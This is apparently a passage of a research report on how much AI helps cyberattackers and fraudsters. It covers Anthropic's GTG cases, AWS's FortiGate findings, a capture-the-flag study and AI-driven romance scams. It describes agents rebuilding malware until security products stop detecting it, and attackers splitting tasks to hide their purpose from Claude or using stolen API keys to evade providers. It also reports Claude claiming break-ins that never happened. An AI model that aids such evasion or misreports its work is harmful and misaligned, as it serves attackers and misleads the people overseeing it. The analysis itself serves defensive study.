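Anthropic inferred the share from the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error a day later. The pace is good evidence that no person was typing each command. But ordinary software can also send requests that fast, so the pace alone isn't enough to distinguish Claude's decisions from the routine work of the programs around it.

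The company has also described Claude's share of the work in different ways. It reported that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. Graham wrote in his testimony that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, with people reviewing or directing the rest. In his spoken testimony, he described it as a share of the work that had previously required people. The actual percentage could be different for each of these measures.

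If the figure is a count of tasks, it depends on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose Claude does 90 tasks and people do ten, so Claude's share is 90%. If the operators split each of Claude's tasks in two, Claude does 180 out of 190, or about 95%, although the work is the same. GTG-1002 split its work into small pieces, partly to hide its purpose from Claude, and this may have raised the measured share.

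Measured by time, people did less of the work than the headline figure suggests. At the midpoints of the ranges Anthropic gives for its two examples, the operator accounts for only 4 or 5% of the total time. Pairing the longest review with the shortest run by Claude raises that share to only about 14%.

The four to six decision points apply to each campaign, and the group had about 30 targets. If every attack had run to completion, the operators would have made 120 to 180 important decisions. The real number was presumably lower because most attacks failed early, but the operators still had to do a good deal of supervision, which limits how many campaigns one operator can run.

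None of these measures shows how much the human share mattered. A surgeon may operate for only a small part of a patient's hospital stay, but the treatment depends on that part. The human share also doesn't show how much uplift the group got, because that depends on what the same people could have done with conventional tools.

The largest omission is probably the scaffolding. Anthropic describes the 10 to 20% as starting campaigns and approving important steps, which seems to leave out the weeks or months people may have spent building the software. Just Security writes that an AI system primarily "planned and executed" the campaign. Anthropic's figures support "executed", but people chose the targets, designed the sequence of phases and wrote the software that made Claude follow it. They did most of that planning before there were any tactical tasks to count.

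## A low-skilled criminal stopped by good defences, 2026

The hackers of GTG-1002 apparently had a state behind them and could build their own attack software. A criminal whose campaign Amazon exposed in February 2026 had far fewer resources and used AI at every stage. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, this Russian speaker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS rates the criminal's own technical skill as low to medium. It thinks one person or a small group ran the campaign, so "the hacker" here may mean several people.

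Neither the hacker nor the AI brought much adversarial skill to the campaign, so it gives some idea of how far AI's knowledge and labour can take a criminal without that skill.

### Weak passwords on the open internet

A firewall controls what passes between an organisation's network and the internet. The firewalls in this campaign were FortiGates, made by the security company Fortinet. Administrators change a FortiGate's settings through a login page that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. The victims had left this page open to the internet, used weak or reused passwords, and didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The hacker's software looked for such pages and tried common passwords. AWS saw no sign that the hacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

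This is roughly what a thief does when walking down a street trying car doors. It takes many repeated attempts, which software can easily make, but the owner of an unlocked car hasn't put up any resistance.

Each firewall's settings contained passwords and a map of the network behind it, and the hacker used these to log in to internal systems. At several organisations, the hacker then copied the complete database of login credentials. The hacker also targeted backup servers, as extortionists often do before they lock a victim's files, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. AWS thinks the hacker may have been preparing for this kind of extortion, but doesn't report that any took place.

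### Accurate plans that the hacker couldn't change

The hacker used at least two commercial AI services. They used one to write software, plan attacks and help with daily work, and turned to the other when stuck inside a particular network. AWS didn't name the services, but Cybersecurity Help's *Russian-speaking threat actor uses AI toolkits to breach 600+ Fortinet firewalls* reports that independent researchers identified them as Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

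The AI also gave advice while intrusions were under way. CyberInsider describes a custom program that passed the hacker's findings to the models, which returned step-by-step plans and ranked the targets. In one case AWS reported, the hacker sent an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into the machines still out of reach.

The AI's plans were good on paper, with time estimates, expected success rates and commands that AWS judged technically accurate. The AI also wrote so much software that AWS would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. Much of the software was crude and broke in unusual situations, but it worked well enough against hundreds of badly protected firewalls.

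The hacker ran into trouble when a network differed from the plan. The hacker's own notes record repeated failures because the victim had already fixed the flaw that the plan relied on, had closed the necessary connection, or ran a version of the software without the flaw. AWS concludes that the hacker couldn't build custom attack code, work out why an attack had failed or think of another approach. In a final assessment of one victim, the hacker wrote that the most important systems were "well-protected". When defences were good, the hacker usually moved on to an easier target.

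The notes show repeated failed attempts, which supports AWS's view that the hacker lacked the ability to continue. Leaving doesn't prove this by itself, because the hacker had hundreds of other networks to choose from, and a skilled attacker would also leave a well-defended network for an easier one. The difference between being unable to continue and choosing not to would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to attack one particular power station and couldn't settle for an easier one.

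The hacker failed at a fairly easy kind of improvisation, adapting to a network that wasn't changing. AWS doesn't describe any security team that noticed the intruder and fought back, and the defences in the hacker's notes were mostly ordinary maintenance that the victims had done beforehand. A defender who changed passwords and disconnected machines during the attack would have been much harder to deal with.

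### An open server

The hacker's operational security was also poor. The hacker left attack plans, stolen credentials, victims' data and the tools' source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Amazon's investigators found it during routine work, so they could read the hacker's own account of what had gone wrong. They shared the technical traces with other companies and helped organisations in several countries respond. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) appeared on 20 February, two days after the last activity AWS lists.

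Almost any chatbot could have explained how to put a password on a server, but the hacker either didn't ask or didn't act on the answer. Operators who don't think about being watched are unlikely to ask an AI how to avoid it, so AI's knowledge of security does little to help the operators who need it most.

This fits the reply to the sceptic, that an operator without adversarial skill will get little help from an AI that also lacks it. But the case is a weak test, because the hacker was short of technical skill too. To find out which mattered more, we would need a similar campaign by someone who understood defenders well but couldn't program. The case is better evidence against Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. At least in early 2026, AI let an unsophisticated attacker work on a very large scale, but the attack was still unsophisticated.

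That conclusion may not last. The campaign ended two months before AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, and a hacker of the same ability might get further with a newer model.

### People who got in the AI's way

A student hacking competition offers some evidence on whether a more capable person would have got more out of the same AI. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of its 95 competitors in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. The competition was a capture the flag contest, in which players score points by finding a short piece of text hidden in each puzzle, for example by breaking a code or taking a program apart. It lasted 24 hours and had 17 puzzles, all new, so the AI models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

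The researchers gave the students a chat assistant that ran on Claude models, and they recorded 2,299 messages. Students with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a known outcome, and those with little experience in 27%. The experienced students gave the AI more information. One high-scoring team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, whereas the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask for a solution. Novices also received most of the refusals, including one for requesting a target's social security number.

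Knowledge of AI partly made up for ignorance of hacking. Among students who knew little about hacking, 64% of those who knew a lot about AI got middling or high scores, while 85% of those who also knew little about AI solved at most one puzzle. The highest scorers knew about both. The groups were small and the students rated their own expertise, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible.

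Before the competition, most students said they wanted to understand the AI's commands before running them. But they typically ran a command and pasted back the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The author of the puzzles read some of the conversations and thought the students were essentially serving as an interface between the AI and the computer. Someone who works like this can't repair a bad plan. The hacker in the firewall campaign may also have followed AI plans that were sound until something unexpected happened, and then been unable to tell what it was.

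Tang and colleagues also tested agents that worked without human help, in 12 combinations of software and model. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 puzzles in about four hours for less than $100, while the worst solved one. The best agent's 4,900 points would have put it second among the human teams, most of which had fewer points even after 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because each agent had up to three attempts at a puzzle and only the best of the 12 is compared with the teams.

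A person who knew what to look for could still improve the best agent's results. When its developers gave it occasional hints on the five puzzles it had failed, it solved two of them. This raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the competition. In one of these puzzles, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file it couldn't download and later suggested that it look at more of the code. The developers didn't give the agent another attempt without hints, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again.

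### What a puzzle leaves out

The students in the competition were racing each other to solve puzzles that nobody was defending. This setup favours an agent working alone in more ways than the penalty-free retries that AISI's undefended networks allowed.

Puzzles are normally designed to have a solution, so an agent that keeps trying is looking for something that exists. The firewall hacker had no such assurance, and may have spent days on networks that had no weakness the AI could find. An agent solving a puzzle also finds out whether its answer is right as soon as it submits the flag. Claude, by contrast, told GTG-1002 about break-ins that hadn't happened, and people had to check its work.

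Agents in the study also got stuck. On one puzzle, an agent tried a wrong solution and then kept rewriting it with slight changes until time ran out. Repeated failures can alert a security team, so a person who can recognise a dead end is probably more useful against an opponent than in a puzzle. But we can't tell from the study how much more useful, or whether the person would recognise the dead end in time.

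### Why improvisation is hard to divide

The reply assumes that an operator can supply the adversarial skill while the AI supplies the technical knowledge. This is easy to imagine for a forged document, which they can prepare together without hurrying, but harder to imagine when an attack goes wrong halfway through.

Suppose a stolen password worked yesterday but fails today. The employee may have changed it as a matter of routine, in which case the intruder should find another. The intruder's software may have a fault that needs fixing. Or the security team may have discovered the intrusion, in which case the intruder should probably get out. To tell which it is, the intruder needs technical clues, such as whether other stolen accounts stopped working at the same moment, and knowledge of how security teams behave when they find someone.

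Suppose the operator understands security teams and the AI understands the clues. Together they have the knowledge they need, but the AI may report only that the login failed, and the operator may not know to ask about the other accounts. Each would have to know enough about the other's subject to recognise what was worth mentioning. They would also have to exchange this information before a security team that has noticed them acts.

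People with different kinds of expertise can improvise together if their knowledge overlaps. A ship's captain who can't repair an engine can still handle a breakdown in a storm by asking the engineer how long the repair will take and whether the ship can keep moving slowly in the meantime. The captain knows enough about engines to ask, and the engineer knows enough about storms to see why the answer matters. An operator who knows nothing about computers has little overlap with an AI that is breaking into one.

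The competition supports part of this argument. The hints that got the agent unstuck were short, but the person who gave them had experience taking programs apart. Students without such knowledge followed the AI when it took the wrong approach. Because no opponent was resisting, the study cannot show how well people and AI combine technical knowledge with an understanding of an opponent.

If the argument is right, the operators who can improvise with AI will mostly be people who already have a fair amount of technical skill. They need AI more for its labour than for its knowledge. This is consistent with CSIS's finding that AI has helped moderately resourced groups most. A gang or militia whose experience is all in dealing with people may benefit less, since that experience may not help when the technical part of a plan fails. An AI that could do all the improvising would remove this difficulty,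 but it would also make the operator's adversarial skill matter less.

### The damage that volume can do

A criminal who can't get past good defences can still do a lot of harm to organisations without them, and some of those organisations are important. CyberInsider reports that the firewall hacker got into an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region and obtained working credentials for its internal network. Taking control of the company's plant from there would be much harder, and would probably require the kind of improvisation this hacker failed at.

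FortiBleed, a larger campaign against the same brand of firewall, shows how many devices attackers can compromise through volume. Greig's *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* (2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service warned about it on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *FortiBleed is still active, with attackers locking admins out of Fortinet firewalls* (2026) reports more than 86,644 compromised devices in 194 countries. The hacker in AWS's report may have been involved, but the evidence is weak. Both campaigns relied on reused passwords, and both sets of attackers left a server open. Help Net Security's *What the Fortibleed campaign means for organizations running FortiGate firewalls* (2026) lists "Technical_support" among the administrator accounts that the FortiBleed attackers created, and CyberInsider reports that the earlier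 hacker used an account with that name at the gas company. But unrelated intruders could easily pick the same harmless-looking name.

Some of the figures are in dispute. In June, when the count was about 74,000 devices, Fortinet said that the data probably came from earlier incidents and password guessing, according to ITPro's *Passwords nicked for nearly 74,000 Fortinet devices*. The researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed some of the data with affected companies and estimated that it covered about half of all internet-facing Fortinet firewalls.

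AI's contribution to FortiBleed is hard to measure. Help Net Security reports that the attackers used an open-source AI agent to scout targets and scan for weaknesses. They also had a large stock of leaked passwords and rented computing power to crack more. The campaign is therefore better evidence of what attacks on poorly defended targets can achieve than of what AI adds to them.

The total financial loss could be very large. California's law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion. To reach that, losses would have to average about $1.7 million for each of the 600 firewalls in AWS's report, which is unlikely, but only about $11,500 per device for FortiBleed. However, the law probably would not treat thousands of separate thefts and ransoms as a single incident, and losses spread over 194 countries are easier to absorb than the same loss in one place.

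The FortiBleed attackers showed more awareness of their opponents than the hacker in AWS's report. Their scripts filtered out decoy systems, which defenders set up to catch intruders, and ranked the remaining victims partly by revenue. They then sold access to criminals who work with ransomware groups and could take over the extortion. A low-skilled hacker with AI could sell access in the same way, leaving someone more experienced to deal with any resistance from the victims.

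## Attackers who gave AI part of the work of evading defenders

The FortiBleed attackers used a script to identify defenders' decoys. Attackers who use AI now commonly give software this kind of work. Guru and colleagues, who gave GTG-1002 its maximum risk score, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 84.4% had used Claude for some kind of evasion. Hiding from defenders is part of operational security, which people are expected to supply according to the reply to the sceptic, so the figure suggests that AI has taken over some of the human share.

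### Much preparation, little live work

In most of this evasion, the adversarial skill went into writing code before an attack. About 65% of the accounts had Claude help disguise a program so that security software wouldn't recognise it, and about 55% wanted help disabling or bypassing that software. Developing hacking tools was also common, at 69%.

Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. An intruder who does this may encounter a security team looking for intruders. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are much less likely to use AI for decisions in a live network than for preparation. The accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

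The 6.5% may also be low because many of the 832 attackers never got into a network, and so couldn't move through one. If only 100 got in, the 54 would be a majority of those who did.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Requests to develop tools fell by 12%, while requests to look up user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%. An attacker who asks for account lookups is usually already inside the system.

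Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of that rise may reflect Anthropic's better detection of dangerous users rather than a real increase. The study also covers only one provider, and only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it probably misses the operators who hide best. Claude graded each attacker's technical sophistication, which is part of the risk score, but this is a smaller concern because the ranking barely changed when the researchers left that part out.

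### Rebuilding tools that defenders had detected

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attackers who gave AI more of the live work. One of them, GTG-20006, spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

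Spies normally use a piece of malware until defenders learn to recognise it, and then have to build another. The time this takes is much of what defenders gain from detecting malware. GTG-20006 had AI agents monitor whether security products had flagged its tools. When a product flagged one, other agents changed the parts that had given it away and rebuilt it, repeating this until the product no longer reacted. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

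In a narrow sense, the agents were improvising, because they changed their plan without waiting for a person when resistance defeated it. But their opponent was a product, and an attacker can get a copy of a product to practise against. The program that beat KataGo had the same advantage, which an attacker facing a bank's security team does not have. If this explanation is right, AI will probably take over the parts of adversarial skill that can be rehearsed first, and people will keep the rest for longer.

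Anthropic doesn't report how often the rebuilt tools worked. It writes that capable attackers can now get past detection faster than defenders can update it, "at least in theory". Staying ahead of security products didn't keep the whole operation secret. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on how the group reached travellers through hotel Wi-Fi.

A criminal case gives another reason for caution. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who had about a dozen AI agents write malware and test it against security products, including Sophos's own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and shortened weeks of work to days. They also recorded that almost all the modules eventually got past the products. But Sophos says in *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* that the test results don't necessarily support this, and that a person reviewed the work between rounds. Sophos has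 an obvious interest in saying its product held up, but the claim is believable because Claude also told GTG-1002 about successes that hadn't happened.

Sophos found this attacker because one of the attacker's machines had somehow been registered under a Sophos customer's account and sent Sophos alerts about the malware in its test folder. This happened even though the attacker had assigned AI to improve operational security. The mistake did not stop the operator, whom Sophos later linked to ransomware attacks and data theft.

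Attackers may also fail to check a disguise that AI makes for them. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a May report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations and padded with harmless code to make it look innocent. The AI that wrote the padding left comments explaining that the code wasn't used. An attacker who read the file before sending it could have deleted them. Google calls this use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental".

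### Thieves who didn't know the building

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates relied on AI to understand the systems they were stealing from. An operator would give Claude a general goal, such as using a stolen credential or retrieving a certain kind of data. Claude then examined the system, wrote and ran programs, summarised what it found and kept going until the task was done. Anthropic says the operator very often may not have understood the victim's system.

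This seems to contradict the idea that people and AI can improvise together only if their knowledge overlaps. The firewall hacker, who also relied on AI plans, gave up when a network differed from the plan. One difference is that Claude could examine the affiliates' targets directly and adjust as it went. Another is speed. In one breach, the affiliates went from first access to mass theft within hours. Thieves who finish before the security team reacts need less operational security and less improvisation.

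The affiliates still had to deal with the victims afterwards, because extortion works only if the victim gives in. After taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, they put it on a public website to increase the pressure. One affiliate also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. Getting a company to pay a bounty as well as extorting it takes some understanding of how companies behave. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude planning either move.

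### One hacktivist and 42 targets

The third attacker, GTG-50029, was a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them.

That is a third of the targets, while the state-backed GTG-1002 got into perhaps four of about 30. The comparison makes the hacktivist look more successful than it should, because a think tank's website is usually easier to break into than a large technology company or a government agency. But one person did work that would once have needed a team, including stealing about 140,000 records that contained people's political opinions and building a search engine where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement.

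Claude helped the hacktivist develop an attack on an undocumented flaw and built a test environment for it. As with GTG-20006, this let the hacktivist practise on a copy before attacking the real target. The finished attack worked on the websites of at least four victims.

The hacktivist also seems to have thought about how victims would respond. At one organisation, the backups had been altered so that restoring them would let the intruder back in. The firewall hacker showed no such foresight. Anthropic doesn't say whether the hacktivist or Claude thought of altering the backups, which matters because anticipating a defender's next move is close to the centre of adversarial skill.

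### Stolen keys to AI services

The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's AI accounts. Software usually connects to a commercial AI model with an API key, a long password that the provider uses to identify and bill the customer. According to Anthropic, a criminal who steals a key can sell it, make the victim pay for the computing, and make the activity look like the victim's. The hacktivist switched between several stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal use.

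The ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks, mostly to attack other organisations, while the company they had stolen it from paid for its use.

Stolen keys help operators hide from the AI provider, as GTG-1002 had tried to do by spreading its work over many accounts. Operators can also buy this kind of cover. Sophos has seen criminals selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that automatically register accounts and pool them, which makes it harder to see who is using which account. Operators who buy access from criminals also have to guard against the sellers. Anthropic found one group selling cheap access to Claude that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

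The cover is also imperfect, since every request still goes to the provider, and Anthropic reconstructed both campaigns in detail. Another group, GTG-50020, used stolen keys to attack roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, aiming to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. AI let the group repeat its attack quickly, but it tried more than a dozen routes to the model and none got past the defences.

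### What people kept for themselves

Across these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. Choosing targets and reviewing results don't always take adversarial skill, as the GTG-1002 case showed, but making money from stolen data often does, because an extortion victim can stall, refuse or call the police.

AI is beginning to help with ransom negotiations too. In one ransomware case that Sophos investigated, the criminals gave the victim a detailed analysis of the stolen data and the legal trouble it could cause while they were negotiating. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote it. A criminal could prepare such an analysis between messages, and Sophos doesn't report that AI decided how much to demand or when to make a threat.

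Attackers may have kept these decisions for themselves for reasons unrelated to AI's weaknesses, as with GTG-1002's approval steps. Anthropic describes these as the decisions that "matter most to" the attackers, and a criminal who doesn't trust human partners with the money is unlikely to trust an agent with it.

The habits of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, are better evidence of what still needs a person. Its agents searched for flaws in security products and collected information while the operators were away. The operators took a more direct part when there was a network to break into, which fits the idea that people supply the skill needed during an intrusion. But against at least some victims, nobody needs to be present for that stage. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that went from scouting a victim to securing lasting access without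 any human action along the way. Its operators ran several campaigns over months and broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic argues against judging how harmful these operations were by how much AI did alone. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but how bad a breach is depends on many other things, such as whose data the intruder reaches. In several of the most serious breaches in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step.

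Attacks can become more autonomous without becoming more severe. Suppose a small company's data would earn a criminal $2,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. An attempt is then worth $200 on average, so it would lose money if it took $500 worth of a skilled hacker's time but make money if an agent could do it for $20. The immediate effect is many more attacks on targets that were previously too small to be profitable. A large bank's data is worth no more than before, and cheaper attempts don't by themselves make its security team easier to beat.

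This partly supports the reply to the sceptic, because a person was in charge throughout some of the worst breaches. However, a person who directs every step might have managed the same breach without AI, only more slowly. Anthropic doesn't give enough detail to tell how much of the damage depended on Claude. These cases therefore show that a severe breach doesn't require an autonomous AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it requires AI at all.

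Attackers who try enough targets may reach an important one by accident. The ShinyHunters affiliates were mostly looking for data to sell or hold for ransom, but they claimed that at one energy company they could remotely control the current in car chargers installed in customers' homes. Using such access to cause a disaster would take a different sort of criminal.

### Where other security teams are more sceptical

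Anthropic says its cases are the most notable it found and aren't typical. Martin points out that the company gives no overall figures for misuse, so readers can't calculate from its report how often attackers work like this.

Sophos wrote in the summer of 2026 that fully autonomous intrusions "remain unconfirmed at scale". It called GTG-1002 an anomaly and cited another security company, GuidePoint, which thinks fears of criminals deploying fully autonomous ransom bots are overstated. Sophos found some criminals trying to hire experts in writing instructions for AI models, and others who dismissed the technology and recommended relying on human skill.

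Talos disagrees with Anthropic about how much an attacker's own skill still matters, and one set of Talos's records helps explain why. An operator had AI build a password-guessing tool. When the tool found nothing, the operator asked for bigger batches and one more username. The tool tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. A better intruder would probably have looked for another way in much sooner.

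The companies may disagree partly because they see different parts of an attack. Anthropic can read what attackers ask Claude to do. Sophos mostly sees what happens on victims' computers, where a command typed by a person may look the same as one sent by an agent. Sophos admits that AI is probably involved in more attacks than any security company can prove. Its doubts are therefore more useful as a warning against exaggeration than as an estimate of how rare these attacks are.

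In November 2026, Google reported that hackers were letting AI agents carry out whole stages of live attacks. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one system, without any human input, exploited flaws that software makers had already fixed. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* links this system to attacks on French websites, mainly in media, entertainment and education. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the paper that attackers were still mostly targeting known weaknesses, but far faster and on a far larger scale. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, and The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against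 critical infrastructure.

These later findings weaken the claim that autonomous attacks are an anomaly, but they give less reason to think that agents have learned to hide. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), Google thinks the current tools "trade stealth for velocity", though it expects this to change. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. They work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, but Google's similar finding makes theirs easier to believe.

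Attackers also no longer have to build the scaffolding that took GTG-1002 so much human effort. ARTEX, a free AI hacking framework, links the stages of an attack for them. ETV Bharat reports an FBI warning that criminals have used it since at least August 2026, and that it lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. GitHub no longer hosts the code, but ARTEX has kept spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some may belong to legitimate security testers, and one user may account for several. But whoever set them up left them where strangers could find them, as the firewall hacker did with an unprotected server.

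## Scam compounds and North Korean remote workers

A hacker may never speak to a victim, but a fraudster usually has to win someone's trust. A wary victim can do little more than ask questions, refuse or walk away, while the police can search homes, freeze accounts and make arrests, and may keep looking for years. Reassuring a doubtful victim is a way of handling opposition, but staying out of prison depends more on operational security. A person or an AI can be very good at one and hopeless at the other.

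### Who does the work in a scam compound

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim online, spends weeks or months building trust, and steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many of these scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates force trafficked people to write the messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with five victims and 145 insiders. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, but 30 held higher positions, such as compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist.

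The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Of these, 87% found victims and built their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% managed the business, laundered money, ran the technology and took over each victim when it was time to extract money. The split may differ elsewhere, but 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers of this kind.

AI already helps with much of the writing. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that they used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from the chat history. None described an AI that built trust with victims entirely by itself. The main reason they gave was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for the AI. That doesn't show whether AI could do the job, and the syndicates could switch to it if the price fell.

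### A week of chatting with strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the job by having volunteers text two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7, inside software that added typos and realistic delays. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

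Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. The volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for trust and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. When the AI forgot one volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. Another asked whether "he" was using AI to answer, and believed the AI when it said it was typing between work projects.

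The sample was so small that the gap between 46% and 18% amounts to about six volunteers. The two partners also recommended different apps, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the AI's productivity app to the human's puzzle game. The human partners were also not professional scammers, who have months of practice.

A larger problem is that the volunteers had little reason to be wary. They had signed up for a study that required them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. Installing an app for someone like that is very different from sending your savings to a stranger. The result fits other evidence that AI is persuasive, but it doesn't show how AI would do against someone who suspected a fraud.

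Workers at real syndicates drop anyone who keeps expressing doubts, much as the firewall hacker moved on from well-defended networks. But some wary people stay in the conversation. One victim told the researchers about refusing to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort, and then asked for help managing his own account, letting the victim decide how much to put in. He talked about their future together only later.

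Insiders said that syndicates leave the final stage to their most skilled people because it requires improvising and responding quickly to resistance, and a mistake could waste weeks of work. They may be right that AI would do worse. But these specialists are a small part of the staff, so replacing them would save little money, and the syndicates have had less reason to try.

### A dating service with mostly artificial people

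Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case in which AI carried on conversations on a much larger scale. A Chinese app studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The users, who had to pay once they ran out of free messages, thought everyone they met was human.

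The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which reassured users who wanted proof that the app was genuine. For their text messages, a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

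The AI handled ordinary conversation, and people stepped in when a user wanted to see a face. AI may eventually do that too. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds already use face-swapping software for short video calls, although a person still has to sit in front of the camera. The stakes were also lower than in an investment scam. A user who is unsure about a match may well spend a few more coins to find out, but wouldn't hand over a pension on the same evidence.

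### What the organisers still supply

Running a scam compound takes several things that a good conversationalist doesn't provide:

- **Moving money.** The syndicates pass their proceeds through complicated chains of transactions so that investigators can't easily follow them.
- **Coerced workers.** They recruit people by deception or trafficking, and keep them there with threats, violence and debt. One insider described a charge for "breathing seaside air".
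- **Premises.** The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built, and others are converted casinos or blocks of flats.
- **Protection from the police.** Compound managers arrange this with local authorities.

The last of these is the clearest example of adversarial skill. It has little to do with persuading victims, since a syndicate with the most persuasive AI could still lose everything in a raid.

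But AI could leave the syndicates with less to protect. A compound with 300 workers needs dormitories and guards, and every worker who escapes can describe what happened there, as many in Gressel's study did. A few people with a rented server would be much harder to find, though they would depend more on an AI provider, which can read their messages and report them.

Human operators decided how to limit this kind of exposure. The managers told workers to avoid Chinese AI models for fear of government surveillance, and 30 of the 34 insiders mentioned disguising their location when they used ChatGPT.

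The handover to a human specialist may also help hide the scam from the provider. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations that stopped before anyone asked for money. None of the filters identified any of them, although Meta's caught nearly all of a set of fake tax demands. Taken one at a time, the romance-baiting messages were friendly. GTG-1002 hid its purpose from Claude by splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks, and a scam syndicate gets a similar benefit from its ordinary division of labour.

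### Workers with borrowed names

North Korea uses workers based in Asia to earn money abroad. They get remote technology jobs under false identities, and their wages help fund the regime and its weapons programmes. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, puts their number in the thousands.

This scheme is closer to the prediction in the reply to the sceptic than the romance scams are. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says these workers used to need years of training at elite universities, which probably limited how many the regime could deploy. The ones Anthropic found using Claude seemed unable to write code, fix faults or send a professional email without it. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job, and another 10% was preparation for interviews. In Anthropic's simulated examples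 of their questions, workers ask what a smiley means and what someone meant by "our first picnic of the season".

If Anthropic is right, AI removed the bottleneck. But the evidence probably understates the workers' skill, because Anthropic sees only what they ask Claude, and they have no reason to ask about faults they can fix alone.

The work also suits someone who depends on AI, because employers don't normally try to defeat their employees. A remote worker who doesn't understand a request can paste it into Claude and answer ten minutes later. The employer becomes an adversary when it checks who the worker is, which happens mainly during hiring. AI helps here too, by writing the application, rehearsing the interview with the worker and assisting during coding tests, but it can't stand in for a real American or physically receive the company's laptop.

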